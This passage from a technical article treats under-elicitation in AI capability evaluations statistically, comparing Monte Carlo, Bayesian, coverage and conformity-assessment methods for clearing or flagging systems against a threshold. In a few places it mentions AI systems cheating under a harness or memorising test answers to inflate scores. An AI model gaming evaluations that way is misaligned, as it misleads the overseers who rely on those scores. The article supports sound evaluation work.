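where g is the gap between the weak and strong set-ups, and r, zero or more, is the shortfall that remains under strong elicitation. Paired runs measure g but provide no information about r, however many tasks they include.

Suppose the evaluator uses the 400 pairs for g and assigns r a half-normal distribution with a scale of 3 points. This adds 2.4 points to the estimate, which becomes 51.2, and raises the standard deviation from 3.6 to 4.1. An assumption that no run has tested has therefore moved the best estimate above the threshold. Trying a third, still stronger set-up would measure part of r but leave a new remainder.

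The gap g can also be negative, since the better scaffold for one model may be the worse one for another. A half-normal distribution for g rules out negative values. An evaluator who isn't sure which set-up is stronger should allow g to take either sign.

### Learning from earlier models

Paired runs on earlier models can provide the shortfall distribution for a new one. A *hierarchical model* treats each model's gap as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the models together. For model j, with measured gap d_j and standard uncertainty s_j, it assumes that

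- d_j is normal with mean b_j and standard deviation s_j
- b_j is half-normal with scale σ
- σ has a prior of its own

The calculation from the four past gaps of 3, 5, 8 and 9 points was a simple version of this, with every s_j set to zero. Including the noise requires a different prior for σ. Noisy gaps never completely rule out σ = 0, so the earlier prior, proportional to 1/σ, gives a posterior with infinite area near zero. This mistake is easy to miss because software may still produce plausible numbers.

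With four gaps, a uniform prior on σ avoids the problem. If each gap has a standard uncertainty of 4.2 points, the mean shortfall predicted for the next model is about 7.6 points, compared with 8.5 if the evaluator treats the gaps as exact. The evaluator can use the predictive distribution as p(b) and update it with paired runs on the new model.

A hierarchical model assumes that the new AI model resembles the earlier ones. It also has the same problem as the strong condition. If every earlier comparison missed the same abilities, the hierarchical model will predict too small a shortfall, with a posterior that is too narrow.

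### The same question in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call the Monte Carlo approach *probabilistic bias analysis*. They draw values for unknown *bias parameters*, such as the share of people who misreport an exposure, and correct the study's result for each draw. They have asked since the early 2000s whether this approximates a Bayesian analysis.

Greenland (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, works through a case in which simple formulas are enough. In a study of sudden infant death and mothers' use of antibiotics during pregnancy, the odds ratio, which measures the strength of the association, was 1.42, with 95% limits of 1.11 and 1.83. Suppose that an unrecorded variable multiplies this ratio by a factor that has a 95% probability of lying between 0.80 and 1.33. If the logarithm of the factor is normally distributed, its mean and variance combine directly with those of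 the study's result, giving an approximate 95% posterior interval of 0.96 to 1.97.

Combining the extremes of both ranges would give 0.83 to 2.29. Greenland objects that this overstates the uncertainty, because large random errors and large biases seldom occur together in the same direction. In the running example, adding the 95% point of the shortfall, 11.8, to the upper limit for the score, 44.9, would likewise give too high a limit, 56.7 points instead of 53.1.

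*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives three conditions under which Monte Carlo bias analysis has an approximately Bayesian interpretation:

- the simulation includes random error as well as bias
- the estimator is approximately efficient, meaning that it uses nearly all the information in the data
- the data provide no information about the bias parameters

The running example satisfies all three conditions. The program draws X as well as b, the share of tasks solved is an efficient estimator, and the score alone does not identify the shortfall. Paired runs violate the third condition unless the evaluator first uses them to update p(b).

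Gustafson and McCandless compared the methods on a study of coffee drinking and pancreatic cancer with 367 patients and 643 controls. They allowed for an unrecorded confounder by putting uniform distributions on its prevalence and on its associations with coffee and cancer. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 1.64 to 4.59 with Monte Carlo and 1.69 to 4.79 with the Bayesian method.

The third condition failed in the example of people misreporting their coffee drinking. In that study, 95% of patients reported drinking coffee. Such a high figure would be very unlikely if only 80% of coffee drinkers reported it accurately, so the data ruled out low values for the share who report accurately. A simple Monte Carlo analysis would still draw those values. The score of 95 points similarly rules out large shortfalls.

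MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, compared probabilistic bias analysis with Bayesian analysis for this kind of misreporting, in theory and with data. They found that the two methods can differ substantially, but that these cases often involve unrealistic priors and are relatively easy to detect. In other cases, the methods appeared to perform equally well.

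A later simulation gave a similar result for missing data. In *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random*, Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 data sets of 100,000 people each, in which the chance that a person's disease status was missing depended on that status. When the priors for the bias parameter were reasonably accurate and precise, Monte Carlo did as well as the Bayesian method.

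With a very vague prior centred on zero, only the Bayesian analysis removed much of the bias. The true value of its bias parameter was 7.85, and the average posterior estimates were 8.83 and 6.36 in the two main scenarios. Kawabata and colleagues attribute the bias reduction to information gained by combining the prior with the data. But the Bayesian software failed to produce results for more than 70 of the data sets, while the Monte Carlo method never failed.

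These findings support using Monte Carlo for a single AI score when the shortfall distribution is carefully chosen. They don't show that a vague distribution becomes safe in a Bayesian analysis, because the additive model contains no information that could correct it.

Practical reasons can also decide the choice. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* deals with another largely one-sided error, in which limited testing left many infections uncounted. The paper uses probabilistic bias analysis because the method is transparent and needs fewer assumptions, and because a full Bayesian model might not have identified all its parameters without very strong priors. By contrast, *Bayesian bias adjustments of the lung cancer SMR in a cohort* recommends the Bayesian method first, partly because it can account for correlations between several biases. An AI evaluator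 would need this if, for example, a change of harness reduced under-elicitation but also gave the system more opportunities to cheat.

### Bayesian methods in metrology

Metrologists also disagree about what a coverage interval means. Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, point out that the GUM's intervals for means are calculated like conventional confidence intervals but interpreted more like Bayesian *credible intervals*, which contain the true value with a stated posterior probability, or like tolerance intervals, which cover a stated share of a distribution. For 16 measurements of the iron content of an ore, with an average of 67.10%, the GUM's 95% interval and the conventional confidence interval are both 66.85% to 67.35%.

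Stoudt and colleagues also report that several statisticians have criticised the Monte Carlo method in Supplement 1. They cite earlier work arguing that some of this criticism applies to how the supplement models the input quantities or reduces the sample to an interval, not to Monte Carlo itself.

Other metrologists have reworked the supplement's examples with explicit priors. *Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty* (van der Veen, Cox and colleagues, 2021) includes a Bayesian treatment of the supplement's mass calibration example. An earlier edition (van der Veen, Cox and colleagues, 2020) also compares a GUM evaluation of a least-squares fit with Bayesian inference for calibrating a torque measuring system.

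In the running example, the evaluator can model the count of 107 successes in 267 tasks directly. With a uniform prior on the share of similar tasks that the system would solve under the same set-up, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 108 and 161. Its mean is 40.1 points and its standard deviation is 3.0, so the normal distribution for X was a good approximation. The evaluator can then draw X from this beta distribution and add the shortfall as before.

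## Checking how often the interval contains the true value

A 95% interval from the Monte Carlo or Bayesian calculation holds 95% of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the measurand. A reader may also want to know the interval's *coverage*, or success rate, which is how often it would contain the true value if the evaluator ran the test many times.

If chance were the only source of error, both figures would be 95%. With a shortfall, the success rate is 95% only as an average over all the shortfalls the evaluator considered possible. A model tested under a given protocol has a single shortfall, and repeating the test does not change it.

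### Coverage at a fixed shortfall

With the half-normal distribution, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the score plus 13.15 points, which gives 53.1 in the running example. Suppose the true shortfall is b. The score x is then normal with mean Y − b and standard deviation 3. The limit is high enough if x + 13.15 is at least Y, so the score may fall at most 13.15 − b points below its own mean. The probability of this is

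coverage = Φ((13.15 − b)/3)

The measurand Y no longer appears in the formula, so the coverage depends only on the shortfall. For the uniform distribution from 0 to 10, the limit is the score plus 11.8 points, so 11.8 replaces 13.15 in the formula. The table also shows the limit that ignores under-elicitation, the score plus 4.9 points.

| True shortfall | No allowance | Half-normal, σ = 6 | Uniform, 0 to 10 |
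|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49% | 99.7% | 99% |
| 8 | 15% | 96% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 85% | 73% |
| 12 | 1% | 65% | 48% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 27% | 14% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 1% | under 1% |

The coverage rates in the half-normal column average exactly 95% over the half-normal distribution. Coverage is above 95% when the shortfall is less than 8.2 points and below 95% when it is more. Under the half-normal distribution, the probability of a shortfall above 8.2 points is 17%.

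Coverage in the uniform column falls to 73% when the shortfall is 10 points, even though the uniform distribution treats every value in its range, including 10, as equally likely. An evaluator can therefore be right about the maximum shortfall and still get an upper limit that is below the true value in more than a quarter of repeated tests.

The average also depends on the assumed distribution being right. If the shortfalls across many evaluations followed a half-normal distribution with σ = 12 instead of 6, the limit would cover the true value 71% of the time. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, four of the five models had a shortfall of at least 16.7 points on the harder questions, and coverage at 16.7 points is 12%.

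Adding test tasks pushes coverage toward 100% or 0%, depending on the size of the shortfall. With 1,068 tasks, u is 1.5 points and the upper limit is the score plus 12.1. Its coverage rises to 92% at a shortfall of 10 points but falls to 3% at 15. In a test with no chance error, coverage would be 100% for shortfalls below 11.8 points and 0% for larger ones.

### The lower limit fails when elicitation is good

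The half-normal distribution also raises the one-sided 95% lower limit from 35.1 to 37.8 points, which is 2.2 points below the score. If the shortfall is b points, the new limit has coverage Φ((b + 2.2)/3), or about 77% when the shortfall is zero. Coverage reaches 95% only when the shortfall is at least about 2.7 points. Under the half-normal distribution, the probability of a smaller shortfall is 35%.

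The upper limit is therefore too low if elicitation was much worse than the evaluator assumed, and the lower limit is too high if elicitation was nearly complete. The probabilistically symmetric interval from 36.6 to 55.0 has both weaknesses. Its coverage is 87% at a shortfall of zero, over 99% at 5 points, 95% at 10 and about 50% at 15.

### An upper limit that holds up to a stated maximum

An evaluator who wants at least 95% coverage for one particular model can plan for the worst case. If the shortfall is at most a, the upper limit is

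score + a + 1.645u

With a = 10, this is 40 + 10 + 4.9 = 54.9 points. Coverage is exactly 95% when the shortfall is 10 and higher when the shortfall is smaller. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The drawback is that the limit is higher than the 51.8 given by the uniform distribution with the same maximum. The method also does not use evidence that small shortfalls are more common than large ones. When the shortfall is 5 points, the interval contains the true value over 99.9% of the time, so the limit is higher than that case requires.

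The guarantee no longer holds if a is too small. An upper limit of score + 14.9 covers the true value 84% of the time when the shortfall is 12 points and 49% of the time when it is 15 points. A cautious evaluator might set a to 27.9 points, the largest ReAct shortfall in Starace's study, but the upper limit for a score of 40 would then be 72.8. Setting a to 60 points, the largest shortfall possible for that score, gives a limit above 100, which rules out no possible true value.

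Adding the separate 95% limits for the shortfall and for chance error gives a limit of 56.7 points. Greenland objected to this kind of sum. Averaged over the half-normal distribution, this limit covers the true value almost 99% of the time, which is more than necessary. But an evaluator who wants 95% coverage at a fixed shortfall of 11.8 points can't add any less to the score.

### Two-sided intervals for a quantity known only within bounds

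Economists face the same problem with *partially identified* quantities, which data can only narrow down to a range, however large the sample. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, use the example of an average with missing data. Suppose 10% of an AI system's runs crash and it solves the task in 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is between 36% and 46%, depending on what would have happened in the crashed runs. More runs would determine the ends of this range more precisely but would not narrow it to a point.

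In the running example, the measurand lies between X and X + a, where X is the average score under the same set-up. An interval can be designed to contain either this whole range or only the true value. To contain the whole range with 95% probability, the interval must extend 1.96u further at each end, which gives 34.1 to 55.9 points when a = 10.

Imbens and Manski show that a shorter interval is enough to cover the true value. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so chance error at the other end hardly matters. The full 5% risk of error can then be assigned to the nearer end. The evaluator doesn't know which end that is, so they use the one-sided factor of 1.645 at both, which gives an interval of 35.1 to 54.9.

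This reasoning fails if the range is narrow, because chance error at either end can then exclude the true value. In the extreme case of a = 0, the factor of 1.645 gives an ordinary 90% interval. The reasoning also leads to the absurd result that an evaluator who allowed for a shortfall of up to 1 point would report a shorter interval (10.9 points) than one who assumed no shortfall (11.8 points).

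Imbens and Manski therefore replace the fixed factor with a value c that depends on the width of the range. For the running example, c solves

Φ(c + a/u) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

| Maximum shortfall a | c | Interval for a score of 40 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 34.1 to 45.9 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 34.5 to 46.5 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 35.0 to 48.0 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 1.645 | 35.1 to 54.9 | 19.9 |

The interval's length now grows steadily with a. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every shortfall from 0 to a, assuming normal chance error and a known u.

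In many economic applications, the width of the range is an estimate. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, points out that Imbens and Manski's most general result depends on an unstated assumption that this width is estimated unusually precisely, which limits where the result applies. The assumption could matter for an evaluator who estimates a from earlier tests, but not for one who simply states a maximum.

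### The dispute over Supplement 1

Metrologists have argued about success rates since JCGM published Supplement 1. In *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, Willink and White want intervals that are as narrow as possible while containing the true value at least as often as stated. They quote a statistician from 1950 who considered it "a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated proportion of times". They argue that this matters in practice because people use uncertainties to manage risks. For example, a biscuit maker may sell underweight packets if they understate a scale's uncertainty, or overfill packets if they overstate it.

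The metrologist Hall gave an example in papers from 2008 and 2009. An engineer measures two components, X₁ and X₂, to find the magnitude √(X₁² + X₂²). If the true components are both close to zero, the 95% interval from Supplement 1 misses the true magnitude every time.

The reason is that every Monte Carlo draw of the magnitude is positive. The probabilistically symmetric interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the draws, so it always starts above zero. If each component has a standard uncertainty s, the lower end is smallest when both estimates are zero, and even then it is

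s√(−2 ln 0.975) ≈ 0.225s

The interval therefore never contains a true magnitude below 0.225s. Without chance error, the symmetric interval in the running example also starts above the observed score, so its coverage at a shortfall of zero would be 0%.

Willink and White also give a less extreme case, in which the measurand is X₁² + X₂², both true values are 10 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3. They report coverage below 90%. A direct calculation with these values gives about 95%, so the published figures seem to contain a mistake. Coverage does fall below 90% when the true values are small compared with the measurement error.

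Supplement 1 can also produce intervals that are too long. Willink and White calculate that when an analyst estimates each of many inputs from only four readings, the Supplement 1 interval is about 1.7 times as long as a conventional interval with the correct success rate.

However, their preferred conventional methods do not solve the problem of an unknown shortfall, b. These methods guarantee a success rate only if the statistical model is correct, and the score contains no information about b. To get a guarantee for one AI model, the evaluator still has to supply a maximum shortfall or additional data.

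Possolo, Toman and Estler replied to some of the critics in 2009, with the defence of Monte Carlo that Stoudt and colleagues cite. JCGM's microwave example supports their point that the choice of interval is part of the problem. When the estimates of both components are zero, the shortest interval for the power loss starts at zero, while the symmetric interval would exclude zero.

Stoudt and colleagues go further and argue that critics expect the wrong thing of these intervals. They interpret a Supplement 1 interval as a prediction of the next draw from the same distribution. K random draws from any continuous distribution, once sorted, divide the number line into K + 1 slots. Before anyone makes the draws, the next value is equally likely to land in each slot. With seven draws of a positive quantity, the interval from zero to the largest draw covers seven of the eight slots, so it has a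 7/8, or 87.5%, chance of containing the next draw.

Such an interval need not contain the distribution's mean. The paper shows this with a "Nemesis" distribution. In the version for a 75% interval, the possible values are 1/9, 1/3 and 27, with probabilities of 9/27, 17/27 and 1/27. The rare value of 27 raises the mean to about 1.25. But the interval leaves out the top 12.5% of the draws, so in a large sample its upper end is 1/3, which is below the mean. A similar distribution exists for any coverage probability below 100%.

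This interpretation explains what the Monte Carlo procedure produces, but it doesn't give an AI evaluator the guarantee that Willink and White want. The next draw is only another combination of a score and a shortfall that the evaluator considers plausible, while a safety decision depends on the actual model's ability. If that model's shortfall is 15 points, an upper limit that is above the next draw 95% of the time will be above the true value in only 27% of repeated tests.

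The dispute continued after that paper. In the subtitle of *On revision of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, Willink (2022) claims to prove "fundamental errors in Bayesian approaches".

### Fixed and redrawn errors in particle physics

Whether 95% is the right figure also depends on what counts as repeating a measurement. Willink and White note that the working group whose 1980 report led to the GUM treated a systematic error as one draw from a population of possible errors. On that view, averaging the coverage over possible shortfalls gives an actual success rate, but across many different evaluations rather than for a single one.

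Particle physicists have tested the difference with simulations. Their detectors count events from both the process under study and background. The expected count also depends on the detector's *efficiency*, the share of relevant events it registers, which physicists know only approximately. A common method averages the probability of each possible count over a distribution for the efficiency, much as the Bayesian calculation averages over the shortfall.

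In *Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics*, Conrad, Botner and colleagues simulated experiments to check 90% intervals from this method. When they held the true efficiency and background fixed, the intervals contained the true signal more than 90% of the time, and the excess grew with the systematic uncertainty. When they drew new values of efficiency and background for each experiment, the coverage was correct except for a small excess that arises because counts are whole numbers.

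Conrad, Botner and colleagues acknowledge in *Coverage of Confidence Intervals for Poisson Statistics in Presence of Systematic Uncertainties* that drawing a new true efficiency each time would in practice mean rebuilding the detector for every experiment. More often, the true efficiency stays the same and physicists' estimates of it vary. In preliminary tests of that situation at two signal strengths, an efficiency uncertainty of 40% raised the coverage from about 92% to 94%.

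Tegenfeldt and Conrad later studied this case more thoroughly in *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*. For efficiency uncertainties of up to 40%, the 90% intervals contained the true signal 92% to 94% of the time.

The table compares the three kinds of simulation with repeated AI tests.

| What changes between experiments | Equivalent in AI testing | Coverage of the physicists' 90% intervals |
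|---|---|---|
| Only the count | Rerunning one model with one set-up | Too high, increasingly so with more uncertainty |
| The count and the true efficiency | Testing a different model and set-up each time | Correct apart from the effect of whole counts |
| The count and the estimated efficiency | Repeating both the test and the measurement of the shortfall | 2 to 4 points too high |

Conrad and colleagues found high coverage in their fixed-error simulations, where they set the efficiency and background to their expected values. The equivalent in the running example is a shortfall near its mean of 4.8 points, where the upper limit also covers the true value over 99% of the time. Coverage falls when the fixed value is far from what the analyst expected, which is why it is low for large shortfalls.

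The physicists' third case is the most useful model for AI evaluators because it includes a new measurement of the systematic effect. Suppose the evaluator estimates the shortfall from paired runs, as in the earlier example with 120 tasks, a measured gap d of 10 points and u_d = 4.0. If the strong set-up draws out the model's full ability, the upper limit

score + d + 1.645√(u² + u_d²) = 40 + 10 + 8.2 = 58.2 points

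has a coverage of about 95% whatever the true shortfall is. The evaluator needs neither a maximum nor a distribution for b, because a larger shortfall tends to produce a larger measured gap. With 400 paired tasks, the limit falls to 56.1. But any shortfall that remains under strong elicitation reduces the coverage.

### A simulation to run

Tegenfeldt and Conrad conclude that analysts can run a coverage study for each new problem and adjust the stated confidence level if necessary. For the half-normal upper limit, this takes only a few lines:

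```
truth = 50
for b in [0, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20]:
    hits = 0
    repeat 100000 times:
        score = normal(truth - b, 3)
        if truth <= score + 13.15:
            hits = hits + 1
    print b, hits / 100000
```

The results should match the half-normal column of the coverage table to within about 0.3 percentage points. Changing the value of truth should make no difference. To check a two-sided interval, the program has to count a hit only if the true value lies between the two ends.

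A more realistic version draws the number of solved tasks from a binomial distribution with 267 tasks and a success probability of (truth − b)/100, then recalculates u and the limit from each simulated score. For shortfalls of 10 and 12 points, this changes the coverage by less than one percentage point. The binomial draw matters more for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100.

The evaluator should then draw a new b from the half-normal distribution on each repetition. The coverage should now be 95%, and any other figure means the program or the limit contains a mistake. Drawing b from a half-normal with σ = 12, without changing the limit, should give about 71%.

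In the simulation, coverage for the half-normal limit drops below 95% at a shortfall of 8.2 points. Reporting this figure beside the limit of 53.1 would let readers compare it with how far they think elicitation fell short, without having to accept the half-normal distribution.

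## Deciding against a threshold: one-sided or symmetric widening

Success rates describe how an interval performs over many tests, but an evaluator with a single score of 40 has to decide how to treat the system that received it. In the running example, extra safeguards apply from 50 points. *Clearing* a system means showing that its measurand is below 50, and *flagging* it means showing that its measurand is above 50, but some scores support neither finding.

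The evaluator clears a system if the upper limit of its interval is at most the threshold of 50, and flags it if the lower limit is at least 50. Under-elicitation weakens only the case for clearing, because hidden ability could put a system above the threshold but not below it.

Symmetric widening leaves the score uncorrected and extends the interval equally on both sides. This also makes flagging harder, even though under-elicitation gives no reason to doubt a high score.

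### Conformance probability

Factories and regulators make similar decisions when they check a product against a legal or technical limit. JCGM (2012), in its guidance on conformity assessment, defines the *conformance probability* as the probability that an item meets a specified requirement. For an upper limit T, this is the probability that the measurand is no greater than T. If the result is normal with estimate y and standard uncertainty u, it equals

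Φ((T − y)/u)

For example, the breakdown voltage of a diode must be no greater than −5.40 V. An engineer measures −5.47 V with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 V. The estimate is 1.4 standard uncertainties below the limit, so the probability that the diode conforms is 92%.

For the system that scored 40, the probability that the measurand is below 50 is 86% with the half-normal shortfall and 88% with the uniform shortfall. In the Monte Carlo program, this probability is the share of draws below 50. An evaluator who ignores under-elicitation would instead calculate Φ(10/3), or 99.96%.

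The probability gives a reader more information than the interval does. The half-normal 95% interval runs from 36.6 to 55.0, so it includes the threshold. JCGM notes that when an interval extends past the limit, nobody can decide conformity from the interval alone. If the whole interval lies within the permitted range, the conformance probability is at least the interval's coverage probability.

Because the upper end of the half-normal 95% interval is a 97.5% limit, a rule based on it would clear only scores up to 35.0. A rule based on the one-sided 95% limit would clear scores up to 36.9.

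### Choosing the required probability

Whether 86% is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that clearing a system that is really above 50 costs r times as much as imposing safeguards on a system that doesn't need them. Under the half-normal distribution, clearing the system that scored 40 has the lower expected cost only if

0.136 × r < 0.864, or r < 6.4

Requiring a 95% probability is the same as setting r at 19. JCGM leaves the choice of limits to business or policy, because that choice depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

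The simplest rule, *simple acceptance*, compares the measured value directly with the limit. If the distribution is symmetric around the measured value, the risk of a wrong decision peaks at about 50%, right beside the limit. The risk can be higher with an uncorrected AI score. Under the half-normal distribution, a system that scores just under 50 would pass despite an 85% probability of being above the threshold.

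A *guard band* is a gap between the limit on the true value and the limit that the tester applies to the measured value. In *guarded acceptance*, the tester's limit is the stricter of the two. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for industrial measurement, sets the gap at two standard uncertainties by default. For normal errors, the probability of accepting a bad item is then at most 2.3%. If an AI evaluator applied the same gap to the corrected score, the half-normal's longer upper tail would raise that maximum to 3.4%.

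*Guarded rejection* puts the gap on the other side of the limit, for cases in which an authority wants clear evidence before it acts. In JCGM's example, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h before they issue a speeding ticket. Their radar device has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

Clearing an AI system is guarded acceptance, and flagging it is guarded rejection. Each decision requires the score to be some distance from the threshold. The two distances don't have to be equal, because one protects against wrongly clearing a system and the other against wrongly flagging one.

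### What each rule clears and flags

The table compares five rules for a threshold of 50. It uses a u of 3 points at every score, which is accurate to about 0.1 points over this range. The confidence levels apply to a score exactly at the limit.

| Rule | Highest score that clears | Lowest score that flags | Confidence when clearing | Confidence when flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall ignored, ±1.645u | 45.1 | 54.9 | 95% only if the shortfall is zero | At least 95% for any shortfall |
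| Half-normal Monte Carlo, one-sided limits | 36.9 | 52.2 | 95% on average over the half-normal | 95% on average over the half-normal |
| Half-normal upper limit, lower end unraised | 36.9 | 54.9 | 95% on average over the half-normal | At least 95% for any shortfall |
| Symmetric quadrature, ±1.96√(u² + σ²) | 36.9 | 63.1 | 95% on average over the half-normal | Over 99.99% |
| Symmetric linear, ±(1.96u + a) | 34.1 | 65.9 | At least 97.5% for any shortfall up to a | Over 99.99% |

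Here σ is 6 and a is 10. "Quadrature" means adding the squares of the uncertainties and taking the square root of the sum. People who use either symmetric rule would normally call the result a 95% interval, although the linear rule has higher coverage than that.

The score of 40 neither clears nor flags the system under any rule that allows for under-elicitation. The system solved 107 tasks, and it would have had to solve 98 or fewer to be cleared.

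Using the half-normal upper limit and leaving the lower limit unraised works best overall. This rule clears the same scores as the full Monte Carlo calculation and flags slightly fewer, but its lower limit doesn't depend on the shape of the shortfall distribution. If elicitation was complete, the Monte Carlo rule flags a system just below the threshold 23% of the time.

### Why the clearing limits agree

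Three of the rules clear scores up to 36.9. The half-normal limit and symmetric quadrature agree because two differences cancel out. As in the earlier hand calculation of the upper limit, the half-normal result has almost exactly twice as much probability in its upper tail as the matching normal distribution, but the one-sided limit also allows twice as much probability above it (5%, instead of the 2.5% above a symmetric 95% interval). Both limits are 1.96√(u² + σ²), or 13.15 points, above the score.

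The same argument holds for a uniform shortfall if the evaluator calculates the symmetric interval exactly. For an error spread evenly between −10 and +10, plus chance, the 97.5% point is 11.8 points above the score, which is also the one-sided 95% limit for a shortfall spread evenly between 0 and 10. Quadrature is less accurate here because it replaces the flat distribution with a normal one of the same standard deviation. It gives 12.7 points, so an evaluator using it can clear scores only up to 37.3 instead of 38.2.

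An evaluator who only wants to know which systems clear can therefore use symmetric widening with little loss.

### What symmetric widening costs

The rules differ much more when a system scores well. A system that solves about 150 of the 267 tasks scores 56. The lower limit, accounting for chance alone, is 51.1, so the evaluator can flag the system with at least 95% confidence, and any shortfall strengthens the finding.

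With symmetric quadrature, the interval runs from 42.9 to 69.1, which includes the threshold, so the evaluator can't flag the system. A normal distribution centred on 56 with a standard deviation of 6.7 gives an 81% probability that the measurand is above 50. The actual probability is 97.7% if there was no shortfall and 99.7% under the half-normal distribution. Symmetric widening takes the possibility that the test understated the system's capability and adds an equal possibility that the test overstated it.

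The next table shows how often each rule would flag four systems in repeated tests. Flagging would be a mistake only for the system whose measurand is just under 50.

| Measurand and shortfall | Half-normal, lower end unraised | Half-normal Monte Carlo | Symmetric quadrature | Symmetric linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 50, no shortfall | 5% | 23% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 60, shortfall of 2 | 85% | 97% | 4% | 0.4% |
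| 60, shortfall of 8 | 16% | 47% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 70, shortfall of 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73% | 38% |

When the shortfall is large, every rule can still miss a dangerous system, as the third row shows. Changing how the lower end is set can't fix this, because the score is too low. But when elicitation is fairly good, symmetric quadrature misses most systems 10 points above the threshold.

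Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. With four times as many, u falls to 1.5 points, and the unraised lower limit flags scores of 52.5 and above, instead of 54.9 and above. Symmetric quadrature still flags only scores of 62.1 and above. Even with unlimited tasks, its cutoff would fall only to 61.8, because it would still subtract 1.96σ for an effect that can't have raised the score.

The loss matters only if someone acts on flags. If a policy applies safeguards to every system that hasn't cleared, a system that scores 56 gets them anyway. But symmetric widening would delay safeguards under a policy that requires proof that a system has crossed the threshold. It would also let a developer argue that a high score is inconclusive because its own elicitation was poor.

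For the same reason, it matters what happens when a score falls between 36.9 and 54.9, where the system is neither cleared nor flagged. JCGM focuses on accepting or rejecting an item but mentions measuring again as a third option. For an AI system, the second measurement should use stronger elicitation, not more tasks under the same set-up.

### When the clearing limits differ

The agreement at 36.9 depends on the symmetric rule using a factor of 1.96. Because clearing is a one-sided decision, an evaluator might switch to 1.645, the usual factor for a one-sided 95% limit. The widening would then be 11.0 points, and scores up to 39.0 would clear. This would be correct if the error were normal and could go either way, but under the half-normal distribution, the new limit has a confidence level of only 90%.

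The two-sided factor was compensating for the wrong distribution. Replacing it with a one-sided factor matches the factor to the decision, but removes that compensation while leaving the wrong distribution in place.

The agreement also fails if σ is small compared with u. Chance error then dominates the sum, which remains nearly normal, so the correct factor approaches 1.645. In the table, u is fixed at 3 points and σ varies.

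| σ | Clears, half-normal limit | Clears, symmetric quadrature | Flags, lower end unraised | Flags, symmetric quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 54.9 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| 6 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 63.1 |
| 12 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

When σ is at least as large as u, the clearing limits agree to within 0.1 points. For smaller σ, symmetric widening is too strict by up to 1 point. The flagging limits move apart as σ grows. With σ = 12, the symmetric rule would not flag a system that scored 74, even though the threshold is 50 and nothing has inflated the score.

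The two distributions agree on the 95% limit but not on the conformance probability. For the score of 40, the symmetric distribution gives a 93% probability of being below 50, while the half-normal gives 86%. The risk of being above the threshold is 6.8% under the symmetric distribution, half the 13.6% under the half-normal. An evaluator who weighs the consequences of mistakes can't take the probability from the symmetric distribution, even though it gives the right clearing limit.

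### The case for symmetric widening

Symmetric widening is easy to calculate and report. A table of scores can give each system one "plus or minus" figure, which readers are less likely to misread than two unequal arms. The symmetric interval is adequate if the only purpose is to clear systems. But as Phillips and colleagues observed about factory measurements, using the larger arm on both sides narrows the range of acceptable readings without any economic benefit.

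Symmetric widening is also the natural choice if the evaluator doesn't know which way the error goes. In the earlier example with equal half-normal distributions for the shortfall and for inflated scores, the combined standard deviation, including chance, is 5.9 points. Using a normal approximation, the evaluator then clears scores up to about 40.2 and flags scores from about 59.8. The evaluator no longer flags the score of 56, which is correct on these assumptions.

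Flagging a system close to the threshold depends heavily on its score not being inflated. At a score of 56 points, the lower limit is only 1.1 points above the threshold, or about 3 of the 267 tasks. If the system had memorised the answers to three tasks that it couldn't otherwise solve, the evaluator could no longer flag it with 95% confidence.

Laboratories check for this kind of error before they flag anything. JCGM describes a screening test for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. A laboratory adds a known amount of the substance to ten samples that contain none and measures them. The readings show no significant systematic error and have a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L. The legal threshold is 2.00 µg/L, so the laboratory treats a sample as suspect from

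2.00 + 1.83 × 0.20 = 2.37 µg/L

The factor of 1.83 comes from a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom and gives 95% confidence. An AI evaluator can run a comparable check by writing new tasks of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls.

Where some inflation remains possible, the evaluator can make a separate allowance for it. If b is at most a and inflation is at most c, the limits are

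upper limit = score + a + 1.645u

lower limit = score − c − 1.645u

With a = 10 and c = 4, the evaluator clears a model that scores 35.1 or lower and flags one that scores 58.9 or higher. The interval's two arms are equally long only if a = c, so an evaluator who widens it symmetrically assumes that scores can be inflated by as much as they can be understated, and should be able to defend that assumption.

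Symmetric widening also suits comparisons between two AI systems, because both scores may have a shortfall and the difference between the shortfalls can be positive or negative. If each score has an independent half-normal shortfall with σ = 6 and a standard uncertainty of 3 points from random error, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 6.6 points. A system would have to score about 11 points lower than another for an evaluator to be 95% confident that it is less capable. Running both systems with the same harness may reduce this figure by making the shortfalls more alike, but not if the harness suits only one of them.

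### Correcting compared with enlarging

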